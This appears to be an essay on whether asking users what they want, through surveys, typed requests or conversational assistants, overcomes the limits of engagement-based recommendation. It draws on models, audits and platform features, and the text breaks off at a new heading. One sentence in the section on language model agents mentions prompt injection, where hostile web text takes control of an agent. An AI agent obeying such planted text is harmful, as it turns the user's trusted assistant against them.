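# Do conversational AI assistants escape the click bottleneck by asking users what they want?

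## Why clicks can mislead a platform about its users, and how asking might help

The click bottleneck is an online platform's inability to tell what benefits its users when it knows them only through behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time. Social feeds, video sites and online shops all face it to some degree, because they have extensive records of what users did but little evidence of whether users were glad they did it. Conversational assistants, which are programs based on large language models that take and answer requests in ordinary language, provide another kind of evidence, because a user can say what they want and the assistant can ask. How far this gets around the bottleneck depends on what clicks leave out and whether users' words can supply it.

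Engagement is measured use of a service, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Treating it as a sign of what people want means relying on revealed preference, which is what we infer a person wants from what they choose or do. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey answer, a request or a conversation. A reflective preference is what they would want with adequate information, time to think and enough self-control. Someone who opens a video app for one recipe and puts the phone down two hours later has a revealed preference for two hours of video. The next morning they may state a preference for twenty minutes. Their reflective preference could differ from both, perhaps an hour on Fridays and nothing during the week.

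Welfare is how well things go for the person. Behaviour and words are only evidence of it. Even satisfying a reflective preference may not improve it, since people sometimes choose badly after careful thought.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express preferences, such as a survey, a settings page or an interview. The most natural way for an assistant to do this is to ask a clarifying question, before answering or acting, about something the request left open. Replying takes user effort, which is the time, thought and attention a user spends on stating wants and answering questions. Asking also creates an opportunity for steering, which means changing what a user says, wants or chooses in a direction that serves the system or its owner.

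### A well-meaning platform that sees only engagement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can fail its users even if its owners want only to make them happy, because the owners judge happiness by engagement. This problem is separate from the usual complaint about social media, that platforms earn money from attention and so take more of it than users would like to give. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping, even while eating, that somebody would move the bowl.

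In the model a person meets a stream of items, say short videos, one after another, and two decision-makers share control of that person. System 1 is quick and impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app in the first place and, whenever system 1 leaves it the chance, whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so system 2's gains and losses stand for welfare. That is a choice, and anyone who thinks a mindless evening has some worth of its own can dispute it. Four quantities then describe the content and the person's alternatives:

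- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the next item starts before system 2 can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call it moreishness.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- *W* is the outside option, the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.

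A session begins with a stretch in which system 2 is interested. It lasts 1/(1−*q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then the interest ends, but the person does not necessarily get up. The videos continue for as long as each one appeals to system 1, and this overrun lasts *p*/(1−*p*) items on average. Every item in it costs *W*, because the person gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two stretches gives

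$$\text{average session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{average net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would fall below zero, system 2 keeps the person off the platform altogether.

For example, a feed of science videos and a feed of celebrity gossip might both have *v* = 6 and *W* = 1. The science videos hold a viewer's real interest for a long time and appeal only moderately to impulse, while the gossip holds real interest briefly and appeals strongly to impulse.

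| | Science feed | Gossip feed |
|---|---|---|
| *q* (system 2 still wants more) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| *p* (impulse carries the viewer on) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wanted items per session | 10 | 2 |
| Unwanted items per session | 1 | 9 |
| Session length | 11 | 11 |
| Net value to the viewer | 49 | 1 |

The science viewer gains 5 on each of ten items and loses 1 on the eleventh. The gossip viewer gains 5 twice and then loses 1 nine times. A platform that counts items watched would rate the two evenings equally, because both viewers watched eleven items.

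More data of the same sort would not help, because the two feeds produce the same share of sessions at every length. A session's length is the sum of two independent waiting times, one that depends on *q* and one that depends on *p*, so swapping the two values doesn't change the distribution of the sum. An A/B test, which compares how random groups of users behave on two versions of a service, would show no difference in session length between the feeds, however many people took part.

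The problem gets worse when the platform's engineers optimise for longer sessions. Suppose the content they find raises *p* and nothing else. Science sessions can then grow from 11 items to 60, of which the viewer still wants only 10, while the net value falls from 49 to zero. The gossip feed has almost no net value left to lose, and a twelfth item brings it to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that where only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. A little past that point, system 2 stops opening the app, so the engineers see engagement climb steadily until the user goes "cold turkey".

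Engagement still has some value as a measure. Content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable too, and when it is, engagement and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold interest for longer while giving less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, a platform that maximises engagement serves its users nearly as well as it could. But its owners cannot tell from session lengths alone which sort of content they have.

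Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), a wider group that includes all three of these researchers, extend the argument beyond media feeds. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, they argue that an algorithm that learns from behaviour will fail to reflect people's preferences whenever psychological bias drives that behaviour. In their view, technical sophistication does not solve the problem, since modern algorithms are already accurate at what they do.

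Clicks can mislead even when nobody is impulsive. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the best option available, but their clicks still don't show how much they value it. Popular items please everyone moderately, while niche items delight a few people and put off the rest. If one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, the model's formula makes a niche item worth 99 to that user and −1 to everyone else, compared with 1 for a popular item in the paper's numerical example. A page with two popular items already draws a click about 84% of the time, so finding the enthusiast can add very little to the click rate, even though it greatly increases the value of that user's visit. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item.

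Besbes and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require asking users questions. The platform shows new users one item of each kind and watches what they pick. In the numerical comparison, for a platform that puts considerable weight on future visits, this reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised users' utility by 53.4%. A platform can therefore learn some of what clicks would otherwise hide by offering choices that reveal more about users' preferences. The remedy works because these users choose what is best for them, which the gossip viewer does not do.

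### What a truthful answer adds

Suppose the platform asks the viewer at the end of a session, "Was this worth your time?" If the viewer answers on a scale, the platform can quickly tell the two feeds apart, since the average session is worth 49 on the science feed and 1 on the gossip feed. The platform learns less from a yes or no, because both averages are above zero. If every wanted item is worth exactly 6, a truthful viewer says yes after 99.7% of science sessions and about 58% of gossip sessions. A single "no" is therefore strong evidence that the feed is moreish, but a single "yes" is only weak evidence that it isn't. Ten answers are nearly always enough, because ten yeses in a row occur 97% of the time on the science feed and less than 1% of the time on the gossip feed.

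A platform needs fewer answers if it times its question well. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a formula for the average net value of a session of any given length. With these numbers, the average rises with every further item on the science feed, but on the gossip feed it peaks at four items and is negative from fourteen onwards. After twenty items, it is 92.5 for science and −6.5 for gossip. If asked then, a truthful science viewer would almost certainly say yes, while a truthful gossip viewer would say yes about 17% of the time. Roughly 15% of sessions on either feed reach twenty items, so the platform would have enough chances to ask. One truthful answer at that point is nearly enough to distinguish the two feeds, which no number of session lengths could do.

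The platform could also ask how much of the session the viewer had wanted. An honest viewer would answer about ten items in eleven for science and two in eleven for gossip. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss a similar question about regretful use, the gap between the time people want to spend and the time they do spend, and suggest using it to gauge moreishness. They warn against making low regret the goal, because people who never open the app have no regretful use, and somewhat moreish content may still be the best on offer.

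They propose using a small number of survey answers to find out how far a platform can trust its clicks. If changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, the platform can keep optimising engagement with some confidence, but if satisfaction falls as engagement rises, it should rely on engagement less. They do not expect surveys to replace behavioural data, because survey answers are orders of magnitude scarcer than clicks and will always be more expensive, so a platform can hardly tune its whole service on them.

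Some of the extra evidence in their account doesn't depend on asking users anything. Long sessions combined with a falling number of visitors point to moreish content. So does a habit of leaving as soon as the feed suggests a break, because a break gives control back to system 2. If autoplay, which starts the next video unprompted, lengthens gossip sessions much more than science sessions, that is also a clue. The strict form of the bottleneck therefore applies only to platforms that look at nothing but time spent, and few large platforms do that. Their ranking formulas typically add up predictions of engagement and of how a user would answer a survey question, such as whether a post was worth their time, along with scores for things like clickbait. Experiments are needed to show how a real feed changes when the survey answers get more weight.

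All of this arithmetic assumes that the user's answer reports system 2's view of the session, with nothing worse than some random noise. The model gives no reason why system 1, the impulsive side of a person, would not influence the answer too. In one extension of the model, the viewer has to pick the next video from a menu, and choosing interrupts system 1. A question might interrupt it in the same way, but an agreeable conversation might equally become one more thing that system 1 does not want to end.

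### What people can say that they cannot click

A satisfaction survey yields one number about a past experience. In whole sentences, people can explain what was wrong and what they want next time, and researchers were proposing to build recommenders around such sentences before conversational assistants were widely used. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, argue that a recommender should keep what it knows about a person in a short, plain-language passage that the person can read and rewrite. Most recommenders store a long row of numbers that nobody can interpret. Under the proposal, one program would write the passage from past ratings, past viewing or the person's own account, and another would recommend items from the passage alone. This restriction matters because an edit gives real control only if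 no hidden record can override it.

In one of the paper's examples, a film viewer's ratings include thumbs down for *The Hangover* and *Saving Private Ryan*. The program infers from the ratings that the viewer dislikes romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated films, and likes films about prison. The viewer then corrects this description. They dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics but like refined romantic comedies, and they accept violence if the cinematography is very good. They like hopeful science fiction at the end of the week, and they enjoy Pixar films but have seen them all. After these corrections, the suggestions change from *The Waterboy* and *The Green Mile* to *Roman Holiday* and *The Iron Giant*.

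Radlinski and colleagues invented the viewer, so the example is not evidence that people's edits improve recommendations. But it does show why a reaction to an item is such weak evidence. A thumbs down has many possible explanations, and the program has to guess which is right, while the viewer can give the reason, with its exceptions and conditions. The paper also points out that a written profile can include aspirations, since people can distinguish what they would like to see in future from how they have behaved.

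Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, make the fullest argument for building on this ability. They want researchers to develop language model agents, programs in which a language model operates other software to complete a task. These agents would find and select content according to the preferences and values a person has put in words. Part of their case is that recommenders that rely on behavioural data tend to increase surveillance and the power of large platforms. Another part, their argument against what they call narrow behaviourism, bears on the click bottleneck.

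People's choices are a good guide to their preferences only if they have adequate information, a decent range of options and the ability to regulate their own conduct. On a feed, people often lack these. Many people complain about moral outrage online but keep engaging with it, partly because each instance does them too little harm to notice, partly because nothing better is in front of them, and partly because they give in to impulse. A recommender that learns from their behaviour will serve them more outrage. Some values also never come up as a choice between items, so no record of clicks could reveal them. Lazar and colleagues say that they care about a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation, but that they have arguably never faced a single decision that would have expressed this.

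A person can tell an assistant such things in a sentence. They can state exclusions ("nothing about my former employer") and purposes ("I have to explain inflation to a class on Thursday"). They can also state higher-order preferences, which are wishes about their own wants and habits ("I always click on arguments between strangers, and I would like to stop"). The viewer on the gossip feed could say, "Two clips and then tell me to go to bed," which gives the number of clips they want, a number the platform can't learn from their eleven-item sessions. Lazar and colleagues compare this to hiring a human assistant, who can generalise at once from a direct instruction, whereas a feed needs months of scrolling. They also expect dialogue to help people reflect, and expect users to ask why something appeared and correct the statement behind it.

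They also list many hurdles. Language models cost more to run than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades. The first step in recommendation, cutting millions of items down to a shortlist, seems to favour one central index, which would bring back the concentrated power they want to escape. They answer that computing costs are falling and that small local models could share the work. Platforms may also adopt only part of the technology and keep the surveillance, and agents acting for users may narrow what people see or leave social media without people. These practical problems are serious, but they don't bear on the value of what users say.

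Three of the hurdles do bear on this question. The first is user burden. People like feeds that demand nothing of them, and where platforms already offer controls, at most a few percent of users use them. Lazar and colleagues admit that they have no easy solution and call for interfaces that strike a judicious balance, which restates the problem. The second is that language models had not yet shown a stable grasp of one person's values over a long period. Lazar and colleagues have a stronger reply here, because they can cite work in which written profiles performed about as well as a standard statistical method, and other work in which a system learned such profiles from conversation. The third is manipulation. Hostile text on a web page can take control of an agent that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection, and an agent that has a detailed portrait of its user and the user's trust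 is a powerful tool for whoever controls it. Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious but not clearly worse than the status quo. That may be true, but it is a modest claim for a system whose appeal is that people will confide in it. They acknowledge that argument cannot settle these points and that the decisive test is to build and evaluate full systems.

Radlinski and colleagues also raise doubts about relying on what users say. When people described their taste in films to researchers, they tended to be vague and rarely named a director or an actor, so choosing or correcting a ready-made phrase may suit them better than writing one. Users of early filtering systems failed to improve their results when they could edit their profiles, but those profiles consisted of keywords, and plain language may be easier to edit well. The most serious doubt is that what people say they want may not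 match what they choose. Users may then reject a profile that accurately describes their behaviour, or never pick the suggestions that come from a profile based on their own statements.

### Four conditions, and four ways to judge success

Asking gets a platform or an assistant past the click bottleneck only if four things hold together.

1. The person can put the want into words. Some wants are easy to state and others are hard to describe until the person sees an example.
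2. The answer tracks welfare. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues it does so by assumption. A real answer may reflect a passing mood, the last item in the session, or the sort of person the speaker would like to be.
3. The answer is worth the effort. One tap after a very long session costs little and is highly informative, but the same question after every clip would be a nuisance.
4. The asker does not bend the answer. A company that profits from viewing time may choose the wording, the moment and the interpretation, and "What would you like to watch next?" already presumes that the viewer is staying.

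Evidence on these conditions is hard to compare because researchers measure success differently. One measure is how well a system predicts a person's later choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment on attitudes to risk that used this measure. AI agents that had data on a person's earlier choices predicted new choices better, on average, than agents that had the person's stated preferences, and as few as two well-selected choices could match the predictive value of the statement. Using this measure means treating the later choices as correct. That is reasonable for deliberate decisions in an experiment but much less so for the feeds in the worked example, where a program that always predicted "one more video" would be right ten times in eleven on either feed. Giving someone a well-selected choice is also a way of asking, so the result counts against open-ended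 statements more than against elicitation in general.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compares what people say matters to them in AI answers with the ratings they then give to particular answers. A rating is more considered than a click because it is a judgement, but people usually give it right after reading, before they can know how the advice turns out.

Another measure is endorsement on reflection: people look at what a system did for them, with time and information, and report whether they approve. This comes closest to reflective preference, but it still relies on what people say, so anyone who can influence their answers may be able to influence their endorsement too. Later regret is measured once the consequences are known, but a system can score perfectly just by giving people nothing to regret. These measures can easily disagree about the same evening.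 If someone watching gossip clips always takes the next one, rates most of them highly and is sorry at midnight, the system succeeds by later choices and ratings but fails by regret.

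## Feeds ranked by what users say they want

A feed can use what users say they want without holding a conversation. The simplest way is to show people some posts, ask whether they want to see more like each one, and put the posts they said yes to first. Researchers can then check how this feed differs from one ranked by engagement, and whether it looks better.

### Asking about each tweet

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) made this comparison in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This newest-first feed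 served as a baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow and nothing else about their behaviour.

Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. They also reported how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and, if it was political, which way it leaned and whether it attacked the other side. People could take part up to four times, and Milli and colleagues collected 1,730 completed surveys.

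With a yes counted as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, the newest-first tweets scored 0.51 on average. The tweets Twitter's algorithm picked scored only about 0.02 higher, and its political tweets scored lower than the newest-first political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. The engagement ranking therefore increased time spent but barely increased how much people said they wanted the tweets they saw, as one would expect from a platform stuck in the click bottleneck.

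The researchers next built a third feed for each person from the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty that person had rated, breaking ties at random. The table compares each feed with the newest-first baseline in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome normally varies. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one. The last column shows a variant described below.

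| Difference from the newest-first feed | Engagement ranking | Ranking by users' answers | Users' answers, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
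| Reader wants tweets like these | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

Ranking by users' answers removed most of the anger, partisanship and hostility that the engagement ranking had added. It did not make the feed calmer than the baseline, perhaps because about half the tweets it ranked came from the engagement ranking.

The large numbers in the bottom row overstate what a real platform could achieve, because the researchers chose the tweets after hearing the answers. A real platform has to predict answers about posts its users have not yet seen, and it will make mistakes. The gain in happiness is also only weak evidence about welfare. The researchers did not check how people felt that evening or a month later. People reported their mood and their preference about the same tweet in the same sitting, and someone who has just enjoyed a tweet will tend to say yes to more of them.

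The political tweets in the feed built from users' answers were less hostile mainly because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents barely fell, from 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed to 33% in the feed built from answers. The feed built from answers also had the largest share of tweets from the reader's side and the smallest share from the other side.

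Milli and colleagues note that earlier research on Facebook by Agan and others found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The effect was the opposite for politics. They suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate, since a considered answer should have weakened a purely impulsive bias. In that case, asking people what they want will reveal the preference accurately, but it won't show whether the preference is good for them or for anybody else.

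Stated preferences can also conflict with each other. Milli and colleagues cite survey research by Rathje and others in which American adults said that social media platforms should not amplify hostile content about the other side. But when people judged tweets one at a time, they accepted plenty of it. A person who approves of each of six attacks on the opposing party may still dislike a feed that contains all six, and researchers cannot learn this by asking about single tweets.

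The variant in the last column deals with part of the problem by taking half a point off any tweet that expressed hostility to its author's political opponents. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted then scored 0.5, still above every tweet that left the reader indifferent, so the penalty only affected choices between tweets with the same answer. Attacks on the reader's opponents fell from 33% of political tweets to 17%. The average answer stayed at about 0.9 because people had said yes to more tweets than the ten places could hold. With so many ties, the rule for breaking them has a lot of influence over the feed, and the researchers chose that rule without asking the users.

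These findings come from one point in 2023, a pool of about twenty tweets per person, and a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The researchers preregistered the comparison between the engagement feed and the baseline, but their analysis of the feeds built from users' answers was exploratory. The results show that ranking by users' answers produces a noticeably different feed from ranking by engagement, but they are much weaker evidence that ranking by answers makes people's lives better.

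### Adding a request to the ranking formula

Users are unlikely to rate twenty tweets every morning. Writing a request such as "more long history videos, please" takes a few seconds, and it applies to thousands of posts if a recommender can use it. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add such requests to an ordinary recommender.

Carroll and colleagues start from the usual ranking formula, a weighted sum of predictions. Each prediction *f* estimates something like the chance that user *u* will click on item *i*, like it or comment on it, and each has a weight *w*. They add one term:

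$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

Here *r* is the user's request in ordinary language, and *v* estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given that request. The sum represents what the user's behaviour suggests, and the new term represents what the user has said. The weight on the request determines how much the user's words count relative to their behaviour.

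Suppose a user asks for history documentaries. A documentary has a predicted engagement of 0.1 and matches the request at 0.9, while a gossip clip has a predicted engagement of 0.6 and matches at 0.1. If the feed multiplies the match by a weight of 0.5 and adds it to predicted engagement, the documentary scores 0.55 and the clip 0.65. The clip still ranks first, and the user may conclude that the request did nothing. The documentary ranks first only when the weight exceeds 0.625, so two platforms that use different weights could return very different feeds for the same request.

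The main technical difficulty is computing *v* fast enough. A large language model can judge whether an item's description fits a request, but a platform with a billion items would need a billion such judgements for every request. Carroll and colleagues avoid this through distillation, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large, slow one. They used MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. One language model summarised the films, a second invented requests that various users might make, and a third scored how well particular films met particular requests. This produced 220,000 examples.

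They then trained two models on these examples. One turns a request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results estimates the score the large model would have assigned. A platform can compute the film embeddings in advance, so each request needs only one new embedding and some quick multiplication. The platform can therefore search the whole catalogue instead of reordering a shortlist already narrowed using clicks. This removes much of the running cost that Lazar and colleagues worried about, but the platform still controls the catalogue and the weights, an arrangement they hoped to change.

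The new term is still a prediction. CTRL-Rec's program estimates from a user's one-sentence request how that user would judge items they have never seen, whereas people in the Twitter audit judged each tweet themselves. The program learned from requests and scores that language models generated.

Carroll and colleagues tried the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a website where film enthusiasts rate films they have watched. Each person spent eight minutes looking for good recommendations with filters for genre and decade, and another eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for typed requests. The first four measures below are answers on a seven-point scale, and the last two are shares of the films recommended. The "reliable" column is based on the researchers' statistical test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons they made.

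| | With typed requests | Filters only | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2 | yes |
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | yes |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.4 | no |
| Share of films already watched | 0.05 | 0.15 | yes |
| Share of films liked | 0.16 | 0.14 | no |

Some participants wanted things they could not have specified with filters. One wanted a film about food that would help explain a problem in anthropology, and another wanted something that would suit both him and his partner. A third made her detailed request vaguer because she did not want to get exactly what she had asked for.

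A sample of 19 can support a claim about a large difference, such as the three-point jump in ease of expression, especially when every person tries both versions. It is far too small to show that two things are equal. By the usual calculation for paired comparisons, 19 people give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about two-thirds as large as the spread of differences between individuals. Typed requests could have made the task moderately more tiring, or moderately reduced the number of films people liked, and this study would probably have missed it. So when Carroll and colleagues write that their system raised satisfaction without reducing engagement, the claim about engagement means only that they did not detect a reduction. The participants were also keen film watchers who knew which version had the new feature.

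"Liked" is also imprecise, because participants pressed a button marked "Interested", which records an intention. The researchers did not check which films people went on to watch.

The study ranked all the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit with the request, and took a weighted average of the two positions, because adding raw scores had worked badly. The request ranking had a weight of 0.995. If the two weights add up to one, engagement gets 0.005, and moving up one place on the request list counts as much as moving up 199 places on the engagement list. MovieLens has about 87,000 films, so the whole engagement list is worth about 437 places on the request list. In practice, the request picks out a few hundred films, and the person's past ratings affect the order among those.

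That is sensible for someone who has sat down to find a film, but it means the study tested a recommender that follows users' instructions almost exactly. Its results are weak evidence of how an even mixture of words and behaviour would perform. On a social feed, where most people type nothing most of the time, the ranking has to rely more on behaviour. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to find the right weight through A/B tests, as they do for other signals, and mention that users could set it themselves. If engineers keep whichever weight produces the longest sessions, they bring back the click bottleneck, because users' words will count only as far as they raise engagement.

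There is some evidence that platforms need not lose much by ranking feeds by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop in which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, meaning more people keep using the service. This agrees with the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people eventually leave a feed that wastes their time. But retention is slow to measure, and a team that has to show results within two weeks may look at time spent instead.

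The choice of behaviour in the formula also matters, because some kinds of behaviour are much closer than others to a statement of what the user wants. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and openness to change, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts on their feeds. Users' own rankings of values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1), but negatively with the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts (−0.15).

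Likes and reposts fitted people's stated values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but replies did not (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People often reply in order to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking formula could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right, a platform could move its feed closer to users' stated values by changing the weights on behaviour it already records, without asking users what they want.

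### Requests on Threads and Instagram

Meta has offered typed requests to far more people than any of these researchers could reach. In February 2026 it introduced Dear Algo on Threads, its service for short text posts. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, a user writes a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, such as podcasts or a television series they haven't caught up with. The request changes their feed for three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. The feature started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

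Both the time limit and the publicity restrict what people can usefully say. Three days is long enough for a request about a basketball final, but too short for a wish to stop clicking on arguments between strangers. Kumari (2026) pointed out in *Threads introduces 'Dear Algo' AI feature to personalise feed* that some people may not want to make their preferences visible to everyone. Someone trying to drink less, for example, is unlikely to announce it just to see fewer posts about wine. People will also tend to make requests that look good or funny in public, which makes those requests worse evidence of what they want.

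Meta removed the second restriction within months by adding a private version called Your Algo. It did so in June 2026, when Threads had more than 500 million monthly users (Republic World, *Meta's Threads Introduces New AI and Community Features*). People can choose whether a private request lasts one, three or seven days (the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, *Meta дозволить керувати алгоритмом Threads*), but even seven days is a short time to change a habit.

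Instagram has a related tool, Your Algorithm, which shows users the topics Instagram's system has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove some. Instagram began testing it in October 2025 on Reels, its short videos, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. To explain the tool, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that as recommendations took over, following an account stopped being a useful way to shape the feed and "the conversation with the system became one-sided" (quoted in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

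The new tool does not let people undo that change. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) says in its full headline that users can personalise their feed unless they want more posts from accounts they follow. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) likewise found that further experiments that month left out some of users' most common requests. A menu of topics lets people choose what the posts they see are about, but not who the posts come from or how much they see.

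Mosseri has an argument for not giving people everything they ask for. In September 2026, as the Australian government planned to make platforms offer a newest-first feed, he told journalists that such feeds favour whoever posts most often. He said that brands post more than professional creators, and creators more than friends, so users would see too many brand posts, use the app less and be less satisfied with it. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа reported his remarks in *Шефът на Инстаграм*, citing the *Guardian*. He has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but he identifies a real weakness in some requests. A person who asks for a newest-first feed probably wants to hear from friends and is guessing that this feed would help. People can say what they want more reliably than they can predict what a ranking rule will do once everyone has it. An assistant that could find out the purpose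 behind the request might serve it better than one that simply obeyed. In the same briefing, Mosseri conceded that Instagram over-optimises what it can measure and undervalues what is harder to measure.

Meta has data that could answer many of the questions in this field, including how many people make requests, whether they read the posts they asked for, whether they renew a request when it expires, and how their answers to satisfaction surveys change. It gives none of these figures in its announcement of Dear Algo or in *User Control*, a list of its feed controls that it updated in March 2026. For now, Dear Algo and Your Algorithm show that a very large platform can accept requests in words, but not that anyone is better off as a result.

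### When people ask for better things than they watch

The usual objection to all such tools is that people request improving content, such as documentaries, and then watch something else, such as car chases. If this is true, a recommender that follows their requests will fill feeds with items that nobody opens. The objection applies to CTRL-Rec, because Carroll and colleagues trained it to handle requests for personal growth, among other kinds. Their study ended before anyone watched a film, so it could not test whether people watch what they request.

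In an older study, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) tracked four months of rentals at an online company that sent customers DVDs by post. They distinguished "should" films, such as documentaries, which people feel they ought to watch, from "want" films, such as action films, which appeal at once. Ordering a disc resembles making a request, since the film arrives days later. How long a customer then keeps the disc roughly indicates how eager they are to watch it once it arrives.

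The same customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films. They were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they rented them when the first was more of a "should" film than the second. This raised the chance of a reversal by 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%. The difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service.

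The objection therefore has some support, but the effect on reversals is small. The return dates also show delay, not rejection. Someone who keeps a documentary for three weeks may then watch it and be very glad of it, or may post it back unopened, and the return date would be the same. Milkman and colleagues interpret the change with experience as a sign that people learn about their own tendency to favour the present and get better at resisting it. Another possible explanation is that some customers simply stopped ordering the documentaries they never got round to watching.

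When someone asks for documentaries and then doesn't watch them, there is a case for treating the request as better evidence of their welfare than the neglect. People make such requests away from temptation, with the whole week in mind. Skipping a documentary may show only that the person was tired that night and an easier film was available. They can put it off each night while still wanting to have seen it, and twenty such nights can add up to an outcome they never chose. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this sort of failure in terms of an impulsive self and a far-sighted self.

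One argument for neglecting such requests is that making one takes no effort and can flatter the person who makes it. Somebody who asks for films about the Thirty Years' War may like the idea of being a person who watches them. By the time they sit down to watch, tired, they also know things they didn't know when they asked, such as how the day went and how dull the first ten minutes were. A light comedy may do them more good, in which case they were wrong earlier about how best to spend the evening.

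On balance, a first request for documentaries is better evidence of what a person wants than a few evenings of neglect, because people put off things that are good for them as well as things that aren't, so we would expect some neglect even if the request was sincere. But if the person has had documentaries available for months and never finished one, they probably don't much want them. If they notice their neglect and renew the request anyway, that is stronger evidence than either the first request or the neglect, because the new request no longer rests on a mistaken idea of how they behave. What people say about the documentaries they did finish is stronger evidence still. If they were usually bored, the request was a mistake. If they were nearly always glad, their difficulty is in getting started, and the feed should keep offering documentaries, perhaps at weekends.

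A formula that adds words and behaviour together does none of this weighing. In the earlier example, if the platform sets the weight on the request at 0.7, the documentary scores 0.73 and the gossip clip 0.67, so the documentary comes first. The user then scrolls past the documentary for a week, and the platform lowers its predicted engagement from 0.1 to 0.02. Its score falls to 0.65, below the clip's. The request still stands, and the user may still mean it, but a week of skipping documentaries on tired evenings has outweighed it without anyone deciding that it should. The platform could instead ask at that point whether the user still wants documentaries, and whether a shorter one on Saturday would suit them better.

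## An interview that helps people describe the feed they want

A written request often omits details about what the user wants. Someone who asks for history documentaries may want lectures or re-enactments, ancient Rome or the Cold War, and may not want a two-hour film on a weeknight. A platform can rely on users to think of these details, or it can ask about them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment in which a program interviewed people about the feed they wanted.

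### Choices that people do not foresee

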